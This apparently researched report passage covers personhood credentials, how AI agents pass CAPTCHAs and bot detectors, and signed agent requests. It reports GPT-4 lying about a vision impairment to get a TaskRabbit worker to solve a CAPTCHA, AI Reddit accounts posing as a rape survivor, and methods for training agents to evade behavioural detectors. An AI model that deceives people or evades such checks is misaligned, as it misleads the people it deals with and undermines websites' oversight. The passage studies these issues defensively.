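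| Vouching | From separate groups of friends | People with few connections |
| Biometrics | By fooling or tampering with a scanner | People whom the scanner reads badly, or who refuse |
| Government document | With a second document or a forgery | About 850 million people with no official ID |

Biometrics come closest to covering everyone, but it is hard for outsiders to check whether a scanner secretly keeps copies or accepts fabricated eye scans. Documents are the easiest to start with, because governments have already done much of the work of checking identities and many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews vouching and other "subjective" alternatives to claims signed by a trusted authority.

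Some systems combine methods. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes one called Proof of Humanity, in which a new member submits a video and a deposit, and an existing member vouches for them. Any other member then has several days to challenge the application, and wins the deposit if an online court finds that the application broke the rules.

### One credential, a different name for every website

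Friedman and Resnick's scheme gave each person one permanent pseudonym in a particular setting. A personhood credential can produce a separate pseudonym for every website. Adler and colleagues sketch one way to do this. Suppose a fan called Maya enrols:

1. Maya's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer checks that she has not enrolled before and adds the public key to a list of valid ones. The secret key stays on the phone.
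2. When she opens an account at the ticket shop, the phone combines the secret key with the shop's name in a calculation that nobody can reverse. The result is a code called a nullifier, which is always the same for Maya at this shop.
3. The phone sends the nullifier with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the shop that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the sender holds a secret key matching some public key on the list, and that the nullifier came from that key.
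4. The shop looks up the nullifier in its records. If it is new, Maya gets an account. If it already has an account or a ban, the shop turns her away.

At a dating site the same key produces a completely different nullifier, and the two companies cannot tell that both belong to Maya. The issuer cannot tell either, because it never had the secret key. (A code computed from her passport number would be much less private, since anyone with a list of passport numbers could work out everybody's codes.)

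The shop's ban therefore lasts as long as Maya's key does, and the dating site never learns of it. An issuer has to replace credentials when people lose their phones, and it will want credentials to expire so that a stolen one doesn't work forever. But a new key would give Maya a new nullifier at every website. If credentials expired every year and each renewal brought a new key, no ban could outlast a year. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that easy replacement could weaken the limit of one credential per person.

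The limit also depends on how many issuers the shop accepts. Adler and colleagues want several, each giving one credential per person, so that people can avoid an issuer they distrust. A shop that accepted three could sell 12 tickets to a buyer with a credential from each, still far fewer than the 273 that Key Investment Group allegedly bought for one concert. The shop could choose issuers whose members rarely overlap, such as governments that each enrol only their own residents.

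### Why AI strengthened the case

Adler and colleagues expected AI to make online deception cheaper and more convincing. Their argument relies on two limits they think AI systems have, which are that they cannot pass as people in the physical world and cannot break modern cryptography. If people have to obtain a credential offline and then prove cryptographically that they hold it, the check should keep working however well software imitates a human visitor, unlike a detector that relies on mouse movements.

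A website could use personhood credentials without banning AI. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on net neutrality. If the consultation had accepted only one comment per credential, whoever ran the bots would have needed credentials from millions of people. A scammer could still tell an AI agent to run a scam from their only verified dating profile, but they would have one profile instead of hundreds and could not easily replace it after a ban.

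Three of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that first developed World ID, the largest system of this kind. The paper states that its authors endorse no particular system, and several of its pages cover what could go wrong.

People without a credential would lose access to any website that required one. Even where credentials were optional, readers might dismiss what an unverified person wrote. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create extra ones for itself. The cryptography hides what people do with their credentials, but it doesn't guarantee that they can get one. Websites would also gain power over their users, because someone banned for accidentally breaking a rule would find the ban as hard to escape as a spammer would.

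Surveillance could continue by other means. Websites can still recognise people by their browsers, and a dishonest site might ask for a photograph of a passport while pretending to check a credential. People who doubt that they are anonymous may also speak less freely, even if they are.

Coercion is harder to deal with. A violent partner or an employer can demand the use of someone's credential, and Ohlhaver and colleagues note that a person's only identity makes an attractive target. They consider being able to cancel and replace a credential a key defence. But if a victim can easily get a new credential, Maya can probably use the same procedure to escape her ban.

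### People paid to be unique

Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman studied what happened when a system called Idena put the idea into practice. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman held its tokens. This conflict of interest is less of a worry than it would be in a favourable study, because their findings are unflattering to Idena.

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, used an online test in place of a party. Every one to three weeks, all its members had the same two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each showed some photographs in two different orders, only one of which told a story. No bots succeeded in creating accounts up to May 2022, when the study period ended. A few quick people probably managed two accounts, or very rarely three. (Software has become so much better at interpreting pictures that this success is a poor guide to how the puzzles would do now.)

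Idena's members earned tokens for passing the test and helping to run the network. To discourage them from selling their accounts, Idena locked a fifth of the tokens each account earned. Withdrawing the locked tokens cancelled the account, so a seller who kept a copy of the secret key could take the tokens after the sale and leave the buyer with nothing. The buyer also had to find someone to pass the test every few weeks.

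These rules discouraged sales, but operators found that they could pay people to keep passing the tests while the operators held the keys. One operator in Russia admitted in December 2020 to finding more than 500 participants. Some operators altered the software so that participants never saw their own keys.

The business was very profitable where wages were low. The median reward per account was $14 a round, and an operator could withdraw $11.20 of it immediately. If a test took half an hour including preparation, that time was worth about $1.09 at Russia's median wage and $0.36 at Indonesia's. Even the lowest reward in the period, $1.60, would have covered half an hour's pay in either country. The researchers don't know what most participants received.

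Idena could not easily act against the operators, because some members had voluntarily pooled their accounts for convenience, and their transactions looked the same as the operators'. In March 2021, Idena let accounts join pools openly, which made many pools visible but also cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts that were independent fell from 62% to 27%, while the share in pools of more than 15 accounts rose from 22% to 61%. By then, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and the distribution of 48% of the rewards.

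The evidence that these operators held other people's keys is strong. In the 31 largest pools, many accounts made the same transactions at almost the same moment and sent their money to the operator. It is less certain that the participants didn't understand what they had given up. Two operators, with about 14% of all accounts, confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. For the rest, Ohlhaver and colleagues rely partly on having found no advertisements for account management and no complaints from customers cheated by a manager. One Egyptian operator shared images of children taking part, though it is unclear whether anyone paid the children.

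Idena did limit the operators' political power by giving each pool one vote, however many accounts it had. Independent members held 27% of the accounts but about 89% of the votes in May 2022, and they used those votes to change the system.

### World ID and its resale market

World, originally Worldcoin, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. It stores a code derived from each scan so that it can recognise anyone who tries to enrol twice, and it rewards participants with cryptocurrency. Adler and colleagues put enrolment at 6 million in July 2024. CoinDesk (2026) reported that World's counter showed 17,912,203 verified people by March 2026. That is about 0.2% of the world's population, so a ticket shop that accepted only World's verification would turn away almost all its customers.

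By August 2024, authorities in several countries had investigated the project. Some had restricted it, saying its data collection broke local law, and some of those restrictions had already ended.

World ID credentials were on sale by 2023. Press reports cited by Ohlhaver and colleagues describe offers on Chinese social media and shopping sites for credentials from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, with one alleged price of $30. The reports don't show how many credentials were sold or whether they worked for the buyers.

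World planned to let people replace a credential by returning to an Orb, and considered having the owner's phone check their face. If a seller can cancel a credential after selling it, buying one becomes risky, as buying an Idena account was. Ohlhaver and colleagues would not expect this risk to end the trade, because on Idena, paying people to keep an account verified was the next-best option once outright purchases had become unattractive.

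### Why renting survives a perfect check

An Orb that never made a mistake would show that a person had not enrolled before, but not who would use the credential afterwards. Repeating the check does little to prevent renting if the owner is willing to come back, as Idena's participants did every few weeks. Even a face scan at every login would only require the owner to be available whenever the renter logs in.

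Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms", in which people open verified accounts and hand them to AI-powered users. They compare these farms to paid CAPTCHA solving, but the farms would operate on a much smaller scale. About 500 hired people could solve dozens of CAPTCHAs a second. If a website allowed one account per person, the same people could open only 500 accounts and could not replace any that were banned.

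That scarcity may still not stop a ticket broker. In the REPS case, the alleged profit on the Beyoncé concert was about $640 per account. If each of the roughly 1,300 accounts had required a different person, and each person had charged $20, the credentials would have cost about 3% of the profit. Finding 1,300 willing people would have been harder, and any of them might have reported the broker.

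The $20 price is invented and may seem low for the use of somebody's identity. Friedman and Resnick expected people to be very reluctant to lend theirs, but unlinkable pseudonyms remove much of the reason to refuse. If the shop bans a borrowed pseudonym, the lender keeps a clean record everywhere else, and a lender who never goes to concerts has lost almost nothing. The feature that protects people's privacy therefore also lowers the price of borrowing a credential. A government could make lending a crime, but to prosecute anyone it would have to find out whose credential the broker had used, which the cryptography prevents.

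### Lending a credential to an agent

Lending a personhood credential to an agent can be legitimate. A fan who sends an agent to buy two tickets would like the shop to know that the agent acts for a real customer. Adler and colleagues suggested using the credentials this way because they worried about agents that openly identify as AI but claim to represent people who don't exist.

World released AgentKit, a tool for such delegation, in March 2026 (Acuna, 2026, *Sam Altman's World teams up with Coinbase*). It lets someone with a World ID authorise agents to prove that a unique human backs them. World argued that when websites block automated visitors to keep out malicious bots, they also block assistants trying to book a restaurant table (PYMNTS, *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*).

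The site learns that one verified person is behind an agent, but not who that person is. A person can connect many agents to the same World ID, and Particle.news' *World Launches AgentKit With Coinbase and Cloudflare’s x402 for Human‑Verified AI Agents* reports that sites can then apply limits per human, such as one free trial. Sites can ask for the proof with a small payment or instead of one. If Maya sent 50 agents to the ticket shop, all 50 would share her limit of four tickets.

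Linking agents in this way can also expose false endorsements. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers many identities and uses them to improve its own reputation. A marketplace that knew one person owned them all would ignore the endorsements. With unlinkable pseudonyms, though, it could know this only for agents on its own site, because another marketplace would have a different pseudonym for the same person. Reid and colleagues also want other agents to recognise a common owner. In an open network with no central operator, that would probably mean giving up some privacy.

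If Maya lends her credential to a broker, the broker's agent can offer the shop the same proof her own agent would. The agent uses up her four tickets, and if it misbehaves, the shop bans her pseudonym. Nobody can use the proof to sue Maya or the broker, because it identifies neither of them. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that holding someone legally liable for an agent requires an identifiable person, which a personhood credential alone does not provide.

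They also hope proofs can remain voluntary. People with trustworthy agents have good reason to supply a proof, so a missing one would start to look suspicious. This argument works only if most people can easily get a credential. The largest system covers 0.2% of humanity, so for now a missing proof is almost no evidence that an agent is untrustworthy.

A proof of personhood works because each human has only one body, and that doesn't carry over to agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that an agent can be forked, or copied, and that it has no body to examine and no legal personality that would make it liable. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews several blockchain standards, most of them not yet final, that would give each agent its own identity. But copying software costs almost nothing, and under a rule of one identity per agent, an operator who copies an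 agent a thousand times is entitled to a thousand identities. Any useful limit has to apply to whoever runs the agents. For many agents that will be a company, which has no iris to scan and can easily start subsidiaries.

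## AI agents that pass as human visitors, 2023 to 2026

A website can apply a rule about AI agents only to visitors it recognises as agents. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 included an early sign of how hard recognising them might become. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested what GPT-4 could do online before its release. In one test, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker jokingly asked whether they were talking to a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

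Websites had dealt with paid CAPTCHA solvers for more than fifteen years, but in this test a program, GPT-4, hired the worker and made up an excuse when the worker became suspicious. Researchers operated the browser and gave the model hints, so the test didn't show that GPT-4 could have done this alone.

By July 2025 an agent could get past a bot check without human help. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operates its own browser, was converting a video for a user when it reached a Cloudflare page that asked visitors to confirm they were human. According to screenshots the user posted on Reddit, it ticked the box and continued, explaining as it worked that the click was necessary to prove it was not a bot. Cloudflare showed it no puzzle, presumably because the background checks had found nothing suspicious about its browser. This single case doesn't show how often agents passed such checks.

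### Solving a puzzle the way a person would

*HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"; Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. The model had to transcribe distorted text in some puzzles, and in others drag a slider into position, click icons in a given order or swap misplaced tiles to restore a picture. It saw the page, chose an action and saw the result, repeating this until it submitted an answer or ran out of steps or time.

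In the simplest version of the test, which scored only the answer, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% of the puzzles. It and three of the other models read every distorted text correctly. Clicking icons in order was much harder, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only 55.5% of the time.

For eight of the ten kinds, the researchers also ran a version that examined the interaction trace, the record of the model's clicks and drags. A correct answer counted only if the trace followed certain rules, which depended on the puzzle:

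- A drag had to cover a reasonable distance without sudden jumps.
- Clicks could not all land in almost exactly the same position relative to the centre of each target.
- The model could not keep repeating the same wrong selection.
- Each move in a tile or board puzzle had to be a legal one.

| Model | Ten kinds, answer only | Ten kinds, cluttered page | Eight kinds, answer only | Same eight, with trace check |
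|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 2.5% |

If Claude Opus 4.6 found the right answer equally often in both versions, the trace check rejected about 73% of its correct answers. The same calculation gives 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which overtook Claude. Solving puzzles and moving like a person therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

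The smaller differences in the table are unreliable. GPT-5.4 restored tiles more often with the stricter check (50.25%) than without it (36.5%), so chance or some other difference between the runs must have had a large effect. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 96.5% to zero on the same puzzle, a much larger change.

The checks are also simulations. Song and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and don't claim to reproduce a commercial detector, which would also examine the browser and network address. Some rules may test the software around the model more than the model itself. If a model decides to drag a piece and its software performs the drag as a single jump, the attempt fails even if the decision was good. An operator could fix that by changing the software, without a better model.

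### Newer models and harder puzzles

The models in HLL date from early 2026 or before. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in November and described existing CAPTCHA benchmarks as largely solved. It introduced 125 new puzzles about space and movement, such as getting a sofa around a corner or working out where a falling block will land. People solved 94.1% of them, taking an average of 33 seconds per puzzle. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%.

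A gap of 20 percentage points is less useful to a website than it sounds. If the ticket shop picked five of these puzzles at random and required all five answers to be right, about 74% of people would pass, and so would 22% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts. Designers of text CAPTCHAs used to aim for a machine success rate of at most 0.01%. The shop would also lose about a quarter of its customers, and the rest would spend nearly three minutes on puzzles.

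The real gap between people and models could be larger or smaller. The people tested were three of the paper's authors, who had not built the puzzles but were probably better at them than the average customer. The models ran at a medium level of reasoning because a person takes only about half a minute. On one set of the puzzles, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose to 83.2% at the highest level, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 29.6% at the lowest level to 74.4% at the highest. An operator willing to wait and pay for more computation could get those rates, unless the website set a strict time limit. *TuringSpace* checked only the final state of each puzzle, so it doesn't show whether the models' movements would have looked human.

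Ding and colleagues classified 380 failed attempts by the three best models and found that misreading the picture caused 57.1% of them, while clicking in the wrong place caused none. The models did worst on tasks that required following moving objects, and even GPT-6 Astra solved only 52.0% of these.

A program generates each puzzle, so a website could show every visitor a new one. The same program can generate training examples with solutions. Ding and colleagues used 55,000 of these examples to train a small model that anyone can download, and its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly ahead of Kimi K3, a model about 300 times its size. Its success rate also rose from 56.4% to 73.6% on a set of ordinary CAPTCHAs of types it had not trained on.

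Anyone who has the program that generates these puzzles can make as much training material as they like, so the puzzles do not meet von Ahn and colleagues' requirement that a CAPTCHA remain secure when attackers know how it works.

### What commercial detectors recognised

Puzzle benchmarks don't test the scoring that decides whether a visitor sees a puzzle. In October 2026 the company Proof of Human published a comparison of five detectors, one of which it sells. Cloudflare's Turnstile detected none of the three AI agents in the test, and hCaptcha detected at most 16% of any agent's visits. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 detected 72% to 100% of each agent's visits but missed a much simpler program, a scripted bot in a disguised browser.

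If the ticket shop received 50,000 visits from disguised agents, a detector that recognised 16% of them would let 42,000 through, and one that recognised 72% would let 14,000 through. To choose between them, the shop would also need to know how many genuine customers each detector blocked.

The founders of Proof of Human had published a similar test under the name of an earlier company, Roundtable. *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five detectors on 150 visits each, split equally between simple scripts, browser-automation tools and AI agents. The detectors detected between 33% and 87% of the visits, and Roundtable's own product detected the most. The test did not measure false positives, and nobody adjusted the agents to avoid detection.

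ChatGPT agent got past reCAPTCHA v3 in that earlier test, and Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* stated flatly that reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect agents in real browsers. By October, Roundtable was reporting that it caught most of them. Google may have improved its detector, or the agents may have run in different browsers. The second explanation is plausible because *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026), a university study that tested live hCaptcha, reCAPTCHA and Turnstile, found that results varied widely with both the detector and the agent's setup. The researchers do not sell a detector.

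Some apparent detections occurred because agents refused to continue. Roundtable counted a visit as detected if hCaptcha showed a puzzle and the agent didn't solve it, but many agents refused to try. Most of those that tried solved the puzzle easily. In Ousat and colleagues' tests, Perplexity's Comet browser declined to submit any login form, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. A ticket broker would choose an agent that didn't refuse, so a detection rate that includes refusals overstates how well a shop could detect the broker's agents.

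hCaptcha disputes the idea that its puzzles no longer work. In a post from February, eight months before the Proof of Human comparison, hCaptcha (2026) claimed that total attack volume regularly fell by 70% to 90% on websites that adopted its paid service. It argued that models still see pictures differently from people in many small ways, and that it quickly replaces any puzzle that software starts to solve. It also complained that some companies selling browser agents were evading detection with the same methods as criminals.

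Both companies could be right, because they measured different things. As with text CAPTCHAs in 2010, the extra cost may drive away operators of cheap scripts. This would greatly reduce the number of attacks but hardly affect a few capable agents. hCaptcha's post gives no detection rate for agents, so it doesn't refute the October result. The figure for the fall in attacks compares customers' websites before and after they bought the service. Companies tend to buy protection when attacks are unusually bad, so some of that fall might have happened anyway.

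Proof of Human has an equally clear interest in the other conclusion. It sells a behaviour-based detector designed partly for online surveys, and its October test used a survey as the task. On its product page, *Invisible, continuous verification*, Roundtable claims to detect 98.8% of agents and to flag 0.2% of legitimate users. At those rates, the ticket shop would catch 49,400 of its 50,000 disguised agents and wrongly stop only 1,900 of its 950,000 human visitors. That would be an excellent result, but the figures come from the company's own benchmark, and people buying tickets in a hurry may behave differently from people filling in a survey.

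### Telling agents from people by how they choose

*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports the research behind this approach. In the study, 97 people completed 30 short tasks, mostly taken from psychology experiments. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed the whole set 50 times. Three of the paper's four authors work for Proof of Human.

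On 13 of the 30 tasks, the models scored about as well as the people. Rmus and colleagues then measured how each participant approached the tasks. For example, in a gambling game with four decks of cards, they recorded how often a player stayed with a deck after winning, switched after losing or repeated the last choice. In the picture CAPTCHAs, people and models were equally accurate but clicked the squares in different orders.

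The researchers trained a classifier for each task to tell people from models. When the classifiers used only the scores on the 13 matched tasks, they would have picked the model from a random pair of one person and one model 55% of the time, little better than guessing. When they used how the work was done, that rose to 88%.

An operator could train a model to act more like a person, so Rmus and colleagues tried this on three of the tasks. One method trained models to copy people's choices. Another also penalised a model when its habits over a whole game, such as how often it repeated its last choice, differed from the human average. They then tested the results with a classifier that had learned to recognise models without this training.

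| Model | Runs that passed as human |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% at most |
| Centaur, trained on 10.7 million human decisions in other experiments | 44% |
| Trained to copy human choices in the same task | 42% |
| Trained to match the habits that the classifier measured | 66% |
| The same method, judged on habits left out of training | 39% |
| The same method, tried on a different task | 20% |

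(The last four rows are averages over five sizes of model. The largest model passed 90.5% of the time when its training had covered the measured habits.)

If those rates applied to the ticket shop's 50,000 disguised agents, at most 10,000 would get through without training, but 33,000 would if they had been trained on the habits the classifier measured. That training helped because the trainers knew what the classifier looked for. Most of the advantage disappeared when the models faced a different task.

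The researchers trained the models to match human averages, but not against the classifier. An attacker who could train against it might pass as human more often. However, the classifier had not been trained on examples from these models, which made detection harder, and a website that obtained such examples could update its own classifier. It is also uncertain how far results from three card and tile games apply to visitors to an ordinary website.

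### Accounts that can hold a conversation

On a forum or dating site, other users may be able to judge whether an account belongs to a person. In 2011, Boshmaf and colleagues' Facebook bots made friends using little more than photographs and random quotations. A bot that uses a language model can now also reply convincingly.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges exchange messages with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. When Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who used internet slang, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Without that instruction, judges chose the same model only 36% of the time.

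Unlike those judges, who knew that one of the two was a machine, most people on a forum aren't looking for one. For several months from late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments without saying that a model had written them. Among other identities, accounts claimed to be a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

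The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as ordinary users' comments did, and that no user had raised the concern that AI might be responsible. After protests about experimenting on people without their consent, the researchers decided not to publish, so the persuasion figures were never peer reviewed. The accounts' success at passing as human is less in doubt, since the moderators had not noticed anything.

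Conversation is therefore a weak check on whether a new account belongs to a person, and an even weaker check on how many people are involved. On r/changemyview, a reader could have met the same research team several times and thought each account was a separate stranger with a different life story.

### Why a measured difference may not last

How long a behavioural difference lasts depends on its cause. If the software that moves an agent's pointer makes it jump across the screen, a programmer can probably fix that quickly. If the agent misreads moving pictures, its operator may have to wait for a better model. Rmus and colleagues expect this weakness to shrink, since many models still process a screen as a series of still images. A habit of choosing differently from people may last longest, because removing it takes training data and computation. However, the experiment by Rmus and colleagues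 suggests that this isn't very difficult once someone has identified the habit.

When a website blocks an agent or shows it a puzzle, the attacker learns that something about the visit looked wrong. The attacker can then change one thing at a time and keep whatever works. Website owners learn much less from the agents they miss, because those agents leave the same records as human visitors.

Rmus and colleagues suggest that websites could keep generating new tasks, so that agents trained on old ones would fail. reCAPTCHA did something similar with its text puzzles in 2010, when a new design could defeat a solver within weeks. But a new puzzle only needs a correct answer, while a behavioural test also needs a record of how people normally behave, which the website would have to collect for each new task before it could safely block anyone. An attacker could pay people to do the same task and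 collect a similar record.

The record would also have to include unusual people. The 97 participants in the study all came from one recruitment website. Someone who has a tremor or is filling in a form in their third language may behave in ways that none of them did. As agents become more like the average person, a website must treat smaller differences as suspicious to keep catching them, and it will stop more customers like these.

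Bot-detection systems can count only traffic that declares itself or matches a known signature, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in an article on the share of web traffic that is automated. A drop in detected agents could therefore be mistaken for a drop in agents. If the ticket shop's detector found 45,000 agents last month and 20,000 this month, the shop couldn't tell from those numbers whether brokers had given up or had bought agents that were better at evading detection.

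## AI agents that sign their requests, 2025 to 2026

For most of the web's history, websites had to work out for themselves whether a visitor was automated. That is getting harder, but many bot operators don't want to hide. A search company wants websites to know that its crawler is genuine, and a company whose assistant buys tickets for ordinary fans probably wants the ticket shop to be able to tell its agent from a broker's.

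Such operators had only poor ways to prove who they were. An agent can put its name in the user-agent string, the label that a browser sends with each request, but anyone can copy the name. The operator can publish a list of its network addresses, but it may share rented addresses with a cloud company's other customers, and a block of its own is expensive. It could also agree on a secret with each website, but this is impractical for an agent that visits millions of them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the main Web Bot Auth protocol, proposes that agents sign every request instead.

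### How a website checks a signature

Suppose that Maya asks a shopping agent to buy her two tickets, and that an invented company called Errand runs the agent.

1. Errand creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a directory, a short file at a standard address on its own website.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign the ticket shop's domain name and Errand's address. It also signs the times when the signature begins and expires, a code that identifies the key, and a tag that marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature.
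3. The agent sends its request with three extra headers, the lines of information that accompany a web request. One holds the signature and another lists what it covers. The third, called Signature-Agent, gives the address where the shop can find Errand's keys.
4. The shop downloads Errand's directory over an encrypted connection and finds the key that matches the code. It keeps a copy for later requests.
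5. The shop uses the key to check the signature, and makes sure that it has not expired.

If the signature is wrong or out of date, the shop should treat it as invalid. If the shop cannot reach the directory, Meunier and Major advise treating the request as unverified, since the shop has learned nothing about the agent. A company that sits between the shop and its visitors, such as Cloudflare, can do all of this for the shop.

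The shop recognises Errand by its address, not its key, so Errand can change keys without losing its record. It publishes the new key beside the old one and later removes the old one. The shop must also record which address each key came from. Otherwise a fraudster could publish a key at their own address, wait for the shop to store it, and then sign requests in Errand's name. Errand could not stop this, because the shop would never check Errand's directory.

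### Copied signatures and stolen keys

Each signature covers the domain name of the site it is sent to, so another website that receives a request from Errand cannot reuse its signature at the ticket shop. But the minimum signature covers nothing else about the request. Until the signature expires, anyone who obtains it could attach it to a different request to the same shop, such as an order instead of a page view. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, which is far longer than most ticket sales last.

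Errand can reduce the risk of replay by also signing the page it wants, whether it is reading or submitting, and a short digest of anything it submits. All of this is optional, partly because most automated requests only fetch a page and longer signatures add to the data sent. The shop can also demand a nonce, a number that works only once, and reject any it has already seen. All the shop's servers would then have to share one instantly updated record of used nonces, which would be a burden during a busy sale. How well the scheme resists replay therefore depends largely on which options each operator and website turns on.

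A stolen private key is worse, since the thief can sign anything. The protocol has no way to cancel a key immediately. Errand can delete the key from the directory, but the shop will accept it until the shop's stored copy of the directory expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's example.

### Who signs and who checks

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group for Web Bot Auth. Its charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, gives April 2026 as the date for sending the main specifications for approval, but the group missed that date. It adopted the signature draft only on 1 September, according to the IETF's document history for *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Slides titled *WebBotAuth Charter* suggest that the delay was partly because the first meeting ended without a clear view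 of what the work should cover.

Companies started using signatures anyway. Cloudflare announced its version in May 2025, and its *The age of agents* added a category of "signed agents" for agents that act for individual users. A guide on a personal blog, *web-bot-auth*, listed OpenAI as signing its Operator agent's requests and Google as experimenting with signatures. It listed Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business AWS and the hosting company Vercel as checking them. The guide predates the April deadline, so the list has probably grown.

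It is much less clear how much agent traffic is signed. Cloudflare reported "significant interest" from bot owners and websites, but that is not a measure of traffic, and Cloudflare sells the service that checks the signatures. Meunier and Major themselves write that most web requests are unsigned.

A signature gives a website an address for the agent but doesn't show what is behind it. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), proposed in June 2026 by two engineers at Cloudflare and one at Amazon, describes a "card" that could supply some of this information. On it, an operator can give its agent's name, a contact address, its purpose and how many requests to expect. The card can also state whether the agent is responding to a user or crawling on its own. A registry is a list of addresses where websites can find such cards, and anybody could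 publish one. Websites could compare an agent's behaviour with its card, but the operator writes the card, and almost every entry is optional. The proposal is unfinished, and its section on privacy so far covers only the access logs that registries keep.

### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the shop knows that someone holding a key from Errand's directory signed those parts of the request. The shop can recognise Errand next time, and nobody without the key can damage Errand's reputation by using its name. Of the four claims an identity check can support, this is good evidence of continuity. It is not evidence that the agent behaves well or that Maya authorised the purchase, and it helps the shop reach someone answerable only if Errand's contact details are real.

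The protocol also doesn't limit an operator to one identity. Meunier and Major write, "Nothing stops an Agent from abandoning a URL and standing up another one," and they don't try to prevent it, because the protocol is for honest operators who want recognition. An operator can also use several addresses at once. The protocol ignores anything after a question mark in a key's address, so changing those characters doesn't create a new identity, but an operator can still put key files at different places on one website or register another domain. A ban therefore works only as long as the operator wants to keep the old address.

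The four-ticket limit is also hard to enforce with signatures. The signature identifies Errand and not Maya, since Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or a role. A personal key would let websites track Maya across the web. If the shop applied its limit to signatures, all of Errand's customers would have to share four tickets. Banning Errand because of one dishonest customer would ban Maya too. The shop still needs her to log in, and the working group's charter excludes authenticating the user.

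A missing signature isn't evidence that a visitor is human. It isn't evidence of evasion either, because people don't sign their requests. A shop can ask an unsigned visitor for a signature, but an ordinary browser can't provide one.

Signing changes the mix of visitors that a detector has to judge. In the earlier invented example, the shop's detector stopped 45,000 disguised agents and 9,500 people. If half of the disguised agents began to sign, it would stop 22,500 of the rest and the same 9,500 people. People would then make up 30% of the visitors it blocked, up from 17%. The shop would have fewer disguised agents to stop, and each block would be more likely to be a mistake, so it might want to make the detector more lenient.

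### When declaring pays

An operator compares what it would get by declaring its agent with what it would get by disguising it. Declaring pays when

A − B > V − pL,

where

- A is the value of the access that the site gives a declared agent.
- B is the cost of the duties that come with it, such as obeying request limits, paying fees and answering complaints.
- V is the value of the access the agent could get in disguise.
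- p is the probability of being caught, and L is what the operator would then lose.

Suppose unrestricted access to the ticket shop would be worth $100,000 a year to Errand, and the shop's detector stops 16% of disguised visits. Disguise would then be worth $84,000 a year. The 16% is hCaptcha's highest rate against any agent in Proof of Human's test, and the other figures are invented.

| | Shop admits declared agents but slows them | Shop blocks declared agents |
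|---|---|---|
| Access when declared | $80,000 | $0 |
| Cost of duties | $5,000 | $0 |
| Access in disguise | $84,000 | $84,000 |
| Expected loss (pL) above which disguise stops paying | $9,000 | $84,000 |

If Errand has a 10% chance of being caught using an undeclared agent, it will declare the agent to the first shop as long as being caught would cost more than $90,000. It would stay away from the second shop only if being caught would cost more than $840,000. So a site that blocks every agent that identifies itself gives operators a strong reason not to identify theirs, however good the cryptography is.

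The loss also varies widely between operators. A well-known company can lose customers, business partners and lawsuits, while a ticket broker who can return under another address loses very little. The broker will probably keep using disguised agents even at a shop that welcomes declared ones. Signing is therefore likely to attract mainly the operators who were already the least trouble. The shop would still need a way to catch the rest, because without one p is close to zero.

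### Perplexity's two disputes

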